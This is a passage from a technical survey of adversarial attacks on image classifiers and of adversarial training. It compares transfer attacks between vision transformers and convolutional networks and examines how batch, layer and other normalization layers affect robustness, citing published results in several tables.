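All five attacks fooled the ResNet-50 itself on at least 98.7% of the images. The ViT seems far more robust than VGG16 under MI-FGSM, with a gap of 43 points, but the gap is 8 points under OPS. The ViT, the surrogate and the radius stayed the same, so most of the ViT's apparent robustness came from the weakness of the attack. A white-box test supports this. In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran MI-FGSM directly on a ViT-B/16 at this radius and fooled it on 97.4% of images.

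I-FGSM takes repeated gradient steps, much like PGD. MI-FGSM adds momentum, which means that it also remembers earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

Directions that persist across steps accumulate while those that keep changing cancel out, so the perturbation depends less on features specific to the surrogate model. PGN and MEF look for perturbations around which the loss stays high, and OPS combines gradients from many random transformations of the input. These methods can need many gradient computations per step, so attacks with the same number of steps can take different amounts of computing time.

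The success rates also include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. An adversarially trained network in the benchmark misclassified 39.7% of images under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. Since the stronger attack made little difference, the network would probably have made most of these errors without an attack. Wang and colleagues also advise saving the attacked images as image files before testing them, because rounding the pixel values can weaken a perturbation.

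### Transfer in both directions

Shao and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between ViTs and convolutional networks, using the one-step FGSM attack at ℓ∞ radii up to 0.1. Attacks computed on convolutional networks caused few errors in ViTs, while attacks computed on ViTs transferred better to convolutional networks. Attacks also transferred well between networks of similar design, such as ViTs of different sizes.

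They attribute the difference to the ViTs' lower sensitivity to high-frequency patterns. In their view, these patterns are specific to each model, so an attack on a ViT has to rely on features that more networks share.

The table below gives MI-FGSM success rates in percent, with white-box results in parentheses. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues, who used the same radius and number of steps but their own sample of images. PiT is a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens between stages.

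| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (99.9) | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.4 | 58.4 | (97.4) | 55.0 |
| PiT-B | 39.4 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 48.0 |
| Swin-T | 28.8 | 48.1 | 21.3 | (95.7) |

The ViT and the ResNet-50 were about equally good surrogates for attacking VGG16. Most of the asymmetry comes from the ViT being hard to attack, even with attacks computed on other transformers. Swin-T uses attention and layer normalization (LN), as the ViT does, but attacks computed on Swin-T fooled the ViT only 21% of the time. Sharing a normalization type therefore doesn't guarantee easy transfer.

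### Attacks designed for transformers

In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) noticed that momentum attacks didn't transfer better from larger DeiT models. Attacks on DeiT-Base transferred worse to a ResNet-152 and a large ViT than attacks on DeiT-Tiny did. Naseer and colleagues asked whether this was a property of transformers or a sign that the attack was poor.

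An ordinary attack uses only the final class token, because that is what the classifier reads. But every block produces its own version of the class token. Naseer and colleagues attack all of them together, which turns one ViT into an ensemble of shallower and deeper networks:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \; \sum_{\ell} L\left(g(c_\ell(x+\delta)), y\right)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the class token after block ℓ and g is the classifier. Since g was designed for the last block's output, a refined version first trains a small module to adapt the class tokens from earlier blocks to g.

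Token gradient regularization (TGR) modifies backpropagation by scaling the gradients after each attention step or MLP and removing the most extreme ones. This is meant to keep a few unusual tokens from determining the whole perturbation.

An attacker can also combine a transformer with a convolutional network:

$$g = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L_{\text{ViT}}}{\lVert\nabla_x L_{\text{ViT}}\rVert_1} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\nabla_x L_{\text{conv}}}{\lVert\nabla_x L_{\text{conv}}\rVert_1}$$

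The attack then steps in the direction sign(g). Dividing by the norms keeps the network with larger gradients from determining the sign of almost every pixel. This attack is a natural test for a defence that relies on poor transfer between the two architectures, such as an ensemble of both. Adding more convolutional networks helps the attack less. With MI-FGSM, attacks computed on a ResNet-50 alone fooled the ViT on 14.5% of images, and those computed on a basic ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled it on 32.2%.

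Liu and colleagues exploit the fact that a ViT does more computation than it needs. Their attack randomly disrupts the surrogate so that the perturbation can't depend on any one part of it:

- It sets some attention scores to zero and swaps attention patterns between heads, the parallel copies of attention within a block.
- It adds tokens from the clean image.
- It averages several copies of each MLP, each with different units switched off.
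- It adds extra tokens that it has trained to make the surrogate more robust.

A learned policy chooses among these operations for each block. The extra tokens alone raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM from 54.1% to as much as 69.8%.

The next table compares attacks computed on a ViT. Each number is an attack's average success rate against four convolutional networks and three other transformers.

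| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 47.9 | Not listed |
| Class tokens of every block | Not listed | 62.3 |
| TGR | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| PGN | 74.9 | Not listed |
| Redundancy attack | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The class-token attack used its own trained surrogate, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others. PGN beat TGR even though PGN wasn't designed for transformers, so a well-chosen general attack may be enough for testing.

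Adversarial training remained effective against transferred attacks. The redundancy attack fooled VGG16 on 90.1% of images but fooled the adversarially trained network on only 44.5%, a few points above that network's error rate under the weakest attacks.

### Surrogates without batch normalization

Removing batch normalization (BN) from a surrogate makes its attacks transfer better. Benz and colleagues attacked VGG19 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with and without BN. The table gives average success rates in percent over five target networks, excluding the surrogate's own architecture.

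| Surrogate | Attack | With BN | Without BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | I-FGSM | 41.6 | 57.8 |
| VGG19 | MI-FGSM | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 69.1 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 79.4 | 90.9 |

The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where removing BN from a ResNet-18 raised the average success rate of I-FGSM from 71.4% to 89.6%.

Benz and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features, which they expect to transfer less well than robust ones. Two of their other results fit this explanation. Attacks on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to ordinary networks. As they trained a surrogate, transfer rose sharply in the early epochs and then slowly declined, which matches their finding that networks learn robust features first.

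The networks without BN were also more robust under white-box attack, so how well a model's adversarial examples fool other models is a poor measure of its own vulnerability.

All the targets in these comparisons were convolutional, and the surrogates had either BN or no normalization. The results don't show whether removing LN from a ViT would make it a better surrogate, or whether surrogates without BN are better at fooling ViTs.

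### Transfer between normalization types

Dong and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between CIFAR-10 networks with different normalization layers. After adversarial training, accuracy was about 50% under white-box attack and about 70% when the attack came from a network with another type of normalization. The LN network, for example, kept 71.3% accuracy against attacks from the BN network and 74.3% against attacks from the instance normalization (IN) network.

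The experiment has no control that transfers attacks between two networks with the same normalization but different random seeds. Those networks would also have different weights, so attacks between them would lose some strength too. The heatmap has only white-box attacks on its diagonal, so it can't show how much of the 20-point difference comes from the normalization layer.

Dong and colleagues also derived an upper bound on transfer. For networks a and b and an ℓ2 radius ε, the attack success rate T satisfies

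$$T \le \frac{R_a + R_b}{\ell_{\min} - G\epsilon\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

$R_a$ and $R_b$ are the networks' average losses on the data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss toward the attacker's chosen class on any image. $G$ is the largest gradient norm, $S$ is an upper limit on the cosine similarity of the two networks' gradients, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how quickly the gradients change.

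Suppose $R_a + R_b = 0.2$, $\ell_{\min} = 4$, G = 2, ε = 0.5 and β = 1. If the gradients can be identical (S = 1), the denominator is 4 − 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and the bound is 11%. If they can be no closer in direction than perpendicular (S = 0), the bound falls only to 10%. With S = 1, raising G to 3 increases the bound from 11% to 27%.

To connect this bound to normalization, Dong and colleagues assume that both networks have the same loss function, the same weights, and the same first and second derivatives of the loss at the normalization layer's output. If γ and σ are also equal, the smaller gradients of per-example layers lower the bound, most of all for IN. This agrees with the low success rate of attacks from the IN network.

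Separately trained networks have different weights, so the assumptions don't hold for the networks in the heatmap. The bound can also be useless in practice because it uses the smallest loss and the largest gradient over all images, so one unusual image can make the denominator zero or negative. Lowering the upper bound doesn't guarantee less transfer either. Benz and colleagues found that removing BN made gradients change direction more slowly but increased transfer.

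Dong and colleagues found that gradients were more similar between two networks that both used stored statistics than between one with batch normalization (BN) and one with instance normalization (IN). If researchers used only BN surrogates to attack a ViT with BN and a ViT with layer normalization (LN), the ViT with LN might look more robust simply because its gradients differ more from the surrogates'. Researchers should therefore use surrogates of both types and check the result with a white-box attack.

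### Choosing a normalization layer at random

Dong and colleagues used weak transfer as the basis for a defence called random normalization aggregation (RNA). Each normalization layer in their ResNet-18 has a BN version and an IN version, and the network picks one at random every time it processes an image. With 20 such layers, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible paths through the network. If an attacker computes a perturbation on one path, the network will almost certainly use a different one at test time.

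Training follows the same principle. The method computes each attack on one random path, then updates the weights using a different one. The results on CIFAR-10, in percent, look impressive:

| ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN | 81.8 | 52.2 | 78.5 | 47.7 |
| LN and BN at random | Not listed | 55.7 | Not listed | 58.7 |
| IN and BN at random | 84.3 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 65.6 |

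The table also contains two warning signs, which suggest that the randomness interfered with the attacks. With IN and BN, accuracy was five points higher under AutoAttack than under ordinary PGD, although AutoAttack is normally stronger. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was slightly higher than on clean images.

A proper test would average the gradient over many random paths at each step. Dong and colleagues mention this technique in their review of earlier work, but none of the attacks in their main results uses it. The software library they used for their other tests, *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), includes such an attack.

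The large number of paths wouldn't necessarily stop this attack, because the error in the estimated average gradient depends on how many paths the attacker samples and how much their gradients vary, not on how many paths exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke an earlier defence that randomly resized and padded images. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small set of fixed random patterns, and considered attacking many more computationally impossible. The 2018 attack optimized over the whole distribution of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

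RNA includes adversarial training, so it may do better than that defence. But until someone tests it with averaged gradients, the 65.6% isn't a reliable estimate of its robust accuracy. The reported tests used ResNets, so they also don't show whether randomly switching between LN and BN would work in a ViT.

### How attention can spread a local change

A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area of the image. In the physical world, the patch could be a sticker on a traffic sign.

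In a ViT with 16×16 patches, the position of a patch attack affects how many tokens it changes. A 16×16 square that lines up with the patch grid changes one token, while the same square shifted by half a patch in both directions changes four. The first attention step can then spread the change to every token, whereas in a convolutional network it spreads gradually between neighbouring positions.

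Attention gives token i the output

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $v_j$ is the content of token j and $s_{ij}$ measures how well token j matches what token i is looking for. With 197 tokens and equal scores, each token receives a weight of about 0.5%. If an attacker raises one token's score by 6, its weight becomes $e^6/(e^6+196)$, or about 67%. If this happens for every i, one small patch dominates the output everywhere.

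LN limits how an attacker can raise a patch's score. Ignoring the learned scale and shift, it gives every token of a Base model the same length, √768 ≈ 27.7. A more extreme patch therefore can't score higher just by producing a longer token, so the attacker has to find a better direction for the token. BN with fixed statistics wouldn't limit the token's length in this way. LN might protect a ViT from some extreme patches, but confirming this would require attacking otherwise identical ViTs with LN and BN.

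### Texture patches and data augmentation

Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50, both without adversarial training, under the Texture Patch Attack, which pastes optimized textures onto the image. The attack used four patches covering at most 10% of the image, an area equal to about 20 of a ViT's 196 input patches. Accuracy under attack was 47.7% for DeiT-S and 19.7% for ResNet-50.

The transformer's large apparent advantage may come from its training, because DeiT-S used three strong augmentations and ResNet-50 used none of them. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained the ResNet with different combinations of these augmentations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

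| Network | Strong augmentation | Clean | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix | 76.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix, RandAugment | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix | 76.4 | 48.6 |

CutMix alone raised the ResNet's accuracy under attack by 29 points. It replaces part of each training image with a piece of another, so the network learns to classify images in which a foreign patch hides part of the object. With all three augmentations, the ResNet and DeiT-S were within a point of each other. With the best combination, the ResNet led by 4.7 points, and by 5.6 points when the attack used ten patches.

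The ResNet used BN throughout, so BN doesn't prevent a network from matching a ViT's robustness to this attack. But Bai and colleagues didn't train DeiT-S without the augmentations, so the effect of attention alone is still unknown. The Texture Patch Attack isn't aimed at attention, and a patch optimized to attract attention from every token could do more damage to DeiT-S.

### Does broader attention help?

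Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue in *PatchGuard* that a ViT is less vulnerable when each token attends to many others. They reason that attention mixes the tokens, so an attacker may need a larger change to the input to produce a given change in the output. Their model detects and locates defects in products and abnormalities in medical scans.

If two tokens each give themselves an attention weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and these weights stay fixed, an attacker must change their contents by +5 and −5 to raise one output by 1 and lower the other by 1. Changes of +1 and −1 would be enough if each token attended only to itself, so mixing makes the required changes five times as large.

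But to raise both outputs by 1, the attacker only has to raise both contents by 1, with or without mixing. An attacker who can choose the direction may therefore avoid the extra perturbation. The derivation by Nafez and colleagues gives an upper limit on the size of the perturbation needed, but a guarantee of robustness would require a lower limit.

They also ran an experiment, sorting brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to in the last layer and then attacking the scans with PGD. The groups with broader attention lost less accuracy in locating abnormalities, with both standard and adversarial training. Adversarial training also broadened attention on its own. The link between broad attention and robustness is a correlation across images, so scans with broad attention might be easier for some other reason.

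PatchGuard adds a term to the training loss that encourages broad attention. On MVTec AD, a set of industrial images, it scored 71.1 out of 100 at detecting defects under a 1,000-step PGD attack, and none of the ten competing methods exceeded 13.7. PatchGuard also used adversarial training and artificial defects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

These tests used small perturbations across the whole image, not patch attacks. Broad attention could help against a patch by giving each token a small weight, but it also exposes every token to the patch. It helps only if the attacker can't raise the patch's attention score enough to dominate the others.

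## Handling normalization during adversarial training

Adversarial training usually updates the weights on attacked images alone. Researchers often add clean images to keep clean accuracy high, but this mixed training can leave a network with almost no robustness. The failure was first attributed to batch normalization (BN), which has to use one set of statistics for both kinds of image. In later experiments, the same failure occurred in networks with layer normalization (LN), including vision transformers (ViTs).

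### One set of statistics for two kinds of image

Mixed training minimizes a weighted sum of the clean loss and the adversarial loss:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

With α = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is standard training. Most experiments use α = 0.5.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used mixed training to bring adversarial training to ImageNet. It recommended BN and found it important for every batch to contain both clean and adversarial images. The trained network kept 74% accuracy under a one-step attack of 16 grey levels but only 1.5% under an iterative attack of the same size. BN may not be the cause of this gap, because training used only one-step attacks.

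In a batch that is half clean and half adversarial, BN computes the mean and variance of the mixture. If one channel has mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ on clean images, and $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$ on adversarial ones, the mixture has

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_c+\mu_a}{2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}{4}$$

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and variance 2 on adversarial images. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 0.5 and variance 1.75. After normalization, the clean images average −0.38 in this channel and the adversarial images +0.38, whereas normalizing them in separate batches would centre both on zero. The running statistics also describe the mixture, so they fit neither kind of image exactly at test time.

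### Clean images in adversarial training on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, measured how much including clean images in adversarial training reduces robustness. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet against 30-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 16 grey levels, and tested it against PGD with up to 2,000 steps. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes it easier to resist than an untargeted attack, so these accuracies (in percent) are not comparable with RobustBench results.

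| Training images | Normalization | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | Shared BN | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| Adversarial only | BN | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| Clean and adversarial | Separate BN, adversarial copy | 64.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| Clean and adversarial | Group normalization (GN) | 67.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 |

Mixed training with shared batch normalization looked like the best method after ten steps, but after 2,000 steps it was 18.3 points behind training on adversarial images alone.

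Xie and Yuille's two-domain hypothesis holds that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions and that BN can't estimate good statistics for their mixture. To test it, they used two copies of every BN layer, one for clean batches and one for adversarial batches, and shared all the convolutions. With the adversarial copy, the network was almost as robust as one trained on adversarial images alone. With the clean copy, it reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% of standard training.

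Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed separate BN layers in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They wanted higher clean accuracy rather than robustness, and gained 0.7 points on ImageNet with a large convolutional network.

The GN result also fits the hypothesis, because GN never mixes the two kinds of image. Among the robust networks in the table, the one with GN had the highest clean accuracy.

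Other results from the same experiments fit the mixed-statistics explanation less well. Removing clean images did not improve robustness steadily. With 60% of the clean images left, accuracy against a 2,000-step attack was 15.3%, lower than with all of them. When Xie and Yuille trained with 5 PGD steps instead of 30, accuracy fell from 20.9% to 0.0% for mixed training with a shared BN, but only from 39.2% to 35.9% for training on adversarial images alone. In mixed training, BN handled both clean and adversarial images whichever attack was used, so mixed statistics alone can't explain why the weaker attack removed all the robustness.

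### Statistics or learned parameters?

Using separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images gives each kind its own mean and variance, as well as its own learned scale γ and shift β. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separated only the scale and shift in a ResNet-50 and let both kinds of image share their statistics. On ImageNet at 4/255, this network was as robust as one with fully separate BN layers, with robust accuracy a little over 34%. The comparison has a small flaw because the adversarial images always used the stored statistics during training, which could itself have helped.

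Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested both parts of the change on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured with the adversarial copy wherever there were two copies.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean, trained at 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, trained at 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
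| Shared | Shared | 88.1 | 7.0 | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| Separate | Shared | 85.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 10.6 |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 23.4 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, separate scale and shift parameters gave the full benefit of separate BN layers, while separate statistics gave less than half. At 8/255, either change alone gave more than 90% of the benefit. The learned parameters therefore matter more, but separate statistics also help.

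A short calculation suggests why both changes can work. With separate statistics for each kind of image k, and a shared γ and β, BN computes

$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma_k}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

The factor in front of x and the constant after it both depend on k, so separate statistics also give the network two different scales and shifts, although these are not free parameters.

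The first row of the table also shows that a weak attack can overstate robustness. At 8/255, the network with everything shared kept 49.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 7.0% under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille had listed small radii and small datasets such as CIFAR-10 as exceptions in which mixed training with a shared BN stays robust. On CIFAR-10, at least, whether that exception holds seems to depend on the attack.

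### How far apart are clean and adversarial images?

Xie and Yuille supported the two-domain hypothesis with a plot of 20 channels in which the running statistics of the two BN copies clearly differed. Zhang and colleagues point out that this comparison is flawed because the two copies also have different scales and shifts, so even identical images would produce different features, and therefore different statistics, in later layers. When they passed clean and adversarial images through the same copy, the two sets of statistics were nearly the same.

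They also trained a network with the statistics swapped, normalizing adversarial images with the statistics of clean images and clean images with those of adversarial ones. At a perturbation size of 16/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary separate BN. If clean statistics were unsuitable for adversarial images, this network should have been much less robust.

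In a ResNet-18 with standard training, random noise of 16/255 shifted the BN statistics about as much as an attack of the same size. The noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, but the attack lowered it to 0%. The size of the shift is therefore a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. This is also evidence against the explanation based on shifted statistics that Awais and colleagues gave for standard training.

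At test time, too, the network's robustness depended on the learned scale and shift. When Zhang and colleagues kept the adversarial scale and shift but recomputed the statistics on clean images, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 46.6%, slightly higher than the original 46.2%. With the clean scale and shift, accuracy was about zero whether the statistics came from clean or adversarial images.

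Despite this criticism, the older explanation is still in use. *DisCoPatch* (2025), a paper on detecting images unlike the training data, attributes BN's difficulties in adversarial settings to the different distributions of clean and adversarial images.

### Two tasks in place of two domains

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a two-task hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the clean and adversarial losses favor different values for the same weights, and a network needs some separate parameters for each task. For example, the clean loss rewards non-robust features, while the adversarial loss penalizes them.

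If this is right, the separate parameters don't have to be in the normalization layers. Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 one shared BN and two final classifiers, one for each kind of image. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 16.5%. Separate BN layers reached 22.5%, and the remaining gap suggests that the tasks also conflict earlier in the network.

Another way to reduce the conflict between the two tasks is to penalize differences between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image, much as TRADES does. With this penalty, a network with a single BN and no separate parameters reached 23.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 68.9% on clean images, compared with 22.5% and 61.8% for separate BN.

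The convolutional weights still have to contain robust features. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its BN layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead retrained just the BN layers of a standard network on adversarial images, its accuracy under attack was 0%. On CIFAR-10, however, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, got moderate robustness by adversarially fine-tuning only the BN layers of a trained network, but not by training only the BN layers of a randomly initialized one. BN's parameters can apparently select useful features that a network already has, and the resulting robustness depends on the dataset and the attack.

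The two-task hypothesis doesn't explain why networks with shared parameters often kept their clean accuracy but lost nearly all their robustness to strong attacks. A conflict between two equally weighted tasks could also have ended in a compromise, with some clean accuracy lost and some robustness kept. The networks may have learned to resist the particular attack used in training without becoming robust, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues saw similar degenerate filters in a fully shared ViT and in ViTs trained on one-step attacks, and one-step training is a well-known cause of this failure. The collapse that Xie and Yuille found with five-step training attacks also fits this explanation. If it is correct, a stronger training attack might prevent the loss of robustness in some mixed training without any change to the normalization layers.

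### Other normalization layers under mixed training

If the two-domain hypothesis is right, layers that normalize each image by itself should avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with LN, GN and instance normalization (IN), and with a ViT. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, in percent.

| Network | Clean, shared | AutoAttack, shared | Clean, separate | AutoAttack, separate |
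|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, BN | 93.7 | 0.5 | 61.8 | 22.5 |
| ResNet, LN | 75.1 | 11.8 | 62.6 | 16.9 |
| ResNet, GN | 81.9 | 14.5 | 70.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet, IN | 92.6 | 1.2 | 52.3 | 16.1 |
| ViT, LN | 92.2 | 1.8 | 58.0 | 12.4 |

"Shared" and "separate" refer to the scale and shift and, in the BN row, also to the statistics. The published labels of the two ViT branches appear to be swapped, so the table uses the robust branch.

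The IN result is hard to reconcile with the two-domain hypothesis, because IN never mixes statistics between images and the network still kept only 1.2% accuracy under attack. The ResNets with LN and GN were more robust with shared parameters, but also lost more clean accuracy. The three networks with the highest clean accuracy were also the only three with almost no robustness, so the layers may differ mainly in whether training favors clean accuracy or robustness.

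Rebuffi and colleagues likewise found that ResNet-50s with a shared LN or GN lost nearly all their robustness on ImageNet, and that a separate scale and shift restored it. This contradicts the 39.0% that Xie and Yuille reported for GN. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger, untargeted attack. The networks and radii also differed, so the attack may not fully explain it, but Xie and Yuille's GN result is no longer good evidence that per-example statistics solve the problem.

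### Removing normalization altogether

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* accepts that the mixture of clean and adversarial images is a problem for BN and solves it by leaving out every BN layer. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the paper reports these accuracies in percent:

| Network | Clean | Clean accuracy lost to adversarial training | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| With BN | 59.28 | 16.78 | 13.57 |
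| Without normalization | 74.06 | 2.00 | 23.56 |

The network without normalization was better on both measures. It also kept a larger share of its correct predictions under attack, 32% compared with 23%.

The advantage of removing BN applies to a training objective that includes clean images. Xie and Yuille kept BN but dropped the clean images, which raised robust accuracy by 18 points, so a 10-point gain from removing BN doesn't prove that BN harms adversarial training in general. A fairer test would add BN networks trained only on adversarial images and BN networks with separate scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images, all at the same perturbation radius.

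The small loss of clean accuracy is also a reason for caution, because in the other mixed-training experiments, high clean accuracy usually came with robustness that disappeared under a stronger attack. Rebuffi and colleagues state that removing BN in this way reduces robustness against stronger attacks. Developers should therefore treat the 23.56% as a result for PGD only and run AutoAttack before using the method.

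### Choosing a method for a network with batch normalization

If robustness is the only goal, training on adversarial images alone is the simplest choice. It needs no second set of parameters, and no method that mixed in clean images was clearly more robust in Xie and Yuille's experiments.

Separate BN layers suit a developer who wants one set of convolutions with a clean mode and a robust mode. The user has to choose the mode without knowing whether an image has been attacked, and the clean mode has almost no robustness. Reporting the clean accuracy of one mode beside the robust accuracy of the other is therefore misleading, since no single mode achieves both. Software that detects attacks and switches modes would become another target for the attacker.

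A network with group normalization (GN) or layer normalization (LN) does not need separate statistics for clean and adversarial examples, but training on both still calls for separate parameters or a penalty on disagreement between the network's predictions for the two. A network without normalization does not need separate statistics either, but it needs special care to train.

Even when every training image is adversarial, BN requires two choices. The first is which statistics to use while computing the training attack. In training mode, every PGD step updates the running statistics with partly optimized adversarial images, while evaluation mode leaves them unchanged. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared both modes on CIFAR-10 with six architectures. Using evaluation mode is a simple change that raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but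 accuracy under AutoAttack changed by less than 0.4 points in either direction.

The second setting concerns the weight updates near the end of training. Xie and Yuille found that the batch means had settled close to the running means, but some batch variances still differed from the running variances. They therefore trained with the running statistics, which the network uses at test time, for the last 10 of 110 epochs. Accuracy against a 2,000-step PGD attack rose from 39.2% to 42.2% when training on adversarial images only, and from 38.3% to 39.9% with separate BN layers. Robustness improved by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points across all 12 configurations they tried.

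### What remains in a transformer with layer normalization

An LN transformer avoids the problems caused by BN's statistics, because clean images can't affect the normalization of adversarial images in the same batch and there are no running statistics for unfinished attacks to distort. Dropout and random block skipping can still make the model behave differently in training and evaluation mode, so developers have to decide whether to leave them on while computing the training attack.

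The conflict between the two tasks remains. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with two-step PGD and tested it with 40-step PGD, both with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured with the adversarial copy of any part that has separate clean and adversarial copies.

| Training images | Separate part | Extra parameters | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
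| Clean only | None | 0 | 82.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial only | None | 0 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Clean and adversarial | None | 0 | 82.4 | 0 |
| Clean and adversarial | LN scales and shifts | 38,000 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Clean and adversarial | Patch embedding | 591,000 | 77.7 | 50.7 |
| Clean and adversarial | Class token | 768 | 77.7 | 49.9 |

When all parameters were shared, mixed training left the ViT with no robustness. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) notes that separate BN layers don't carry over directly to ViTs, but a separate scale and shift for each LN served the same purpose here.

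The class token restored as much robustness as the LN parameters did, adding 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. In this ViT, the classifier uses the average of the other tokens, so the class token can affect the prediction only through attention. It acts as a signal for which task to perform. Since the class token is outside the normalization layers and was equally effective, the failure can't be specific to LN.

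A developer can also blend the two class tokens to get a mode between the clean and the robust one. As the blend moves toward the adversarial token, the ViT's clean accuracy gradually falls and its robustness rises. Blending fails for two separately trained ViTs, where an equal blend of all the weights had a clean accuracy of 0.14%.

For robustness alone, mixed training had little benefit for this ViT. Training only on adversarial images gave about 6 points more robust accuracy than mixed training with a separate class token, and clean accuracy was less than 1 point lower. Changing α from 0.5 to 0.4, which gives the adversarial loss more weight, raised the class-token version's robust accuracy from 49.9% to 52.2%, still 4 points below training only on adversarial images.

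These results also affect comparisons between ViTs with LN and BN under adversarial training. If the training data included clean images, the BN version would be affected by mixed statistics as well as conflicting tasks, and both versions could end up near 0%. Training both on adversarial images alone avoids this. Researchers should also compute the training attacks with BN in evaluation mode, so that unfinished attacks don't distort the running statistics, which only the BN version has.

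## Training a robust vision transformer

The stem and the training procedure together can change the robust accuracy of a small ViT on ImageNet by 16 points. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, added one change at a time to a ViT and to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that also uses layer normalization (LN). Their full recipe for ViT-S, which has 22 million weights, runs as follows:

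1. Start from a ViT that already has standard training on ImageNet.
2. Replace its patch embedding with a small stack of convolutions and continue standard training until clean accuracy recovers.
3. Switch to adversarial images, computed with two steps of Auto-PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.
4. Use strong augmentation (RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing).
5. Train for 300 epochs with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.05. The learning rate rises to 0.001 over the first 20 epochs, then falls along a cosine curve.
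6. Keep the checkpoint that does best under a quick attack on separate validation images, and test it with AutoAttack.

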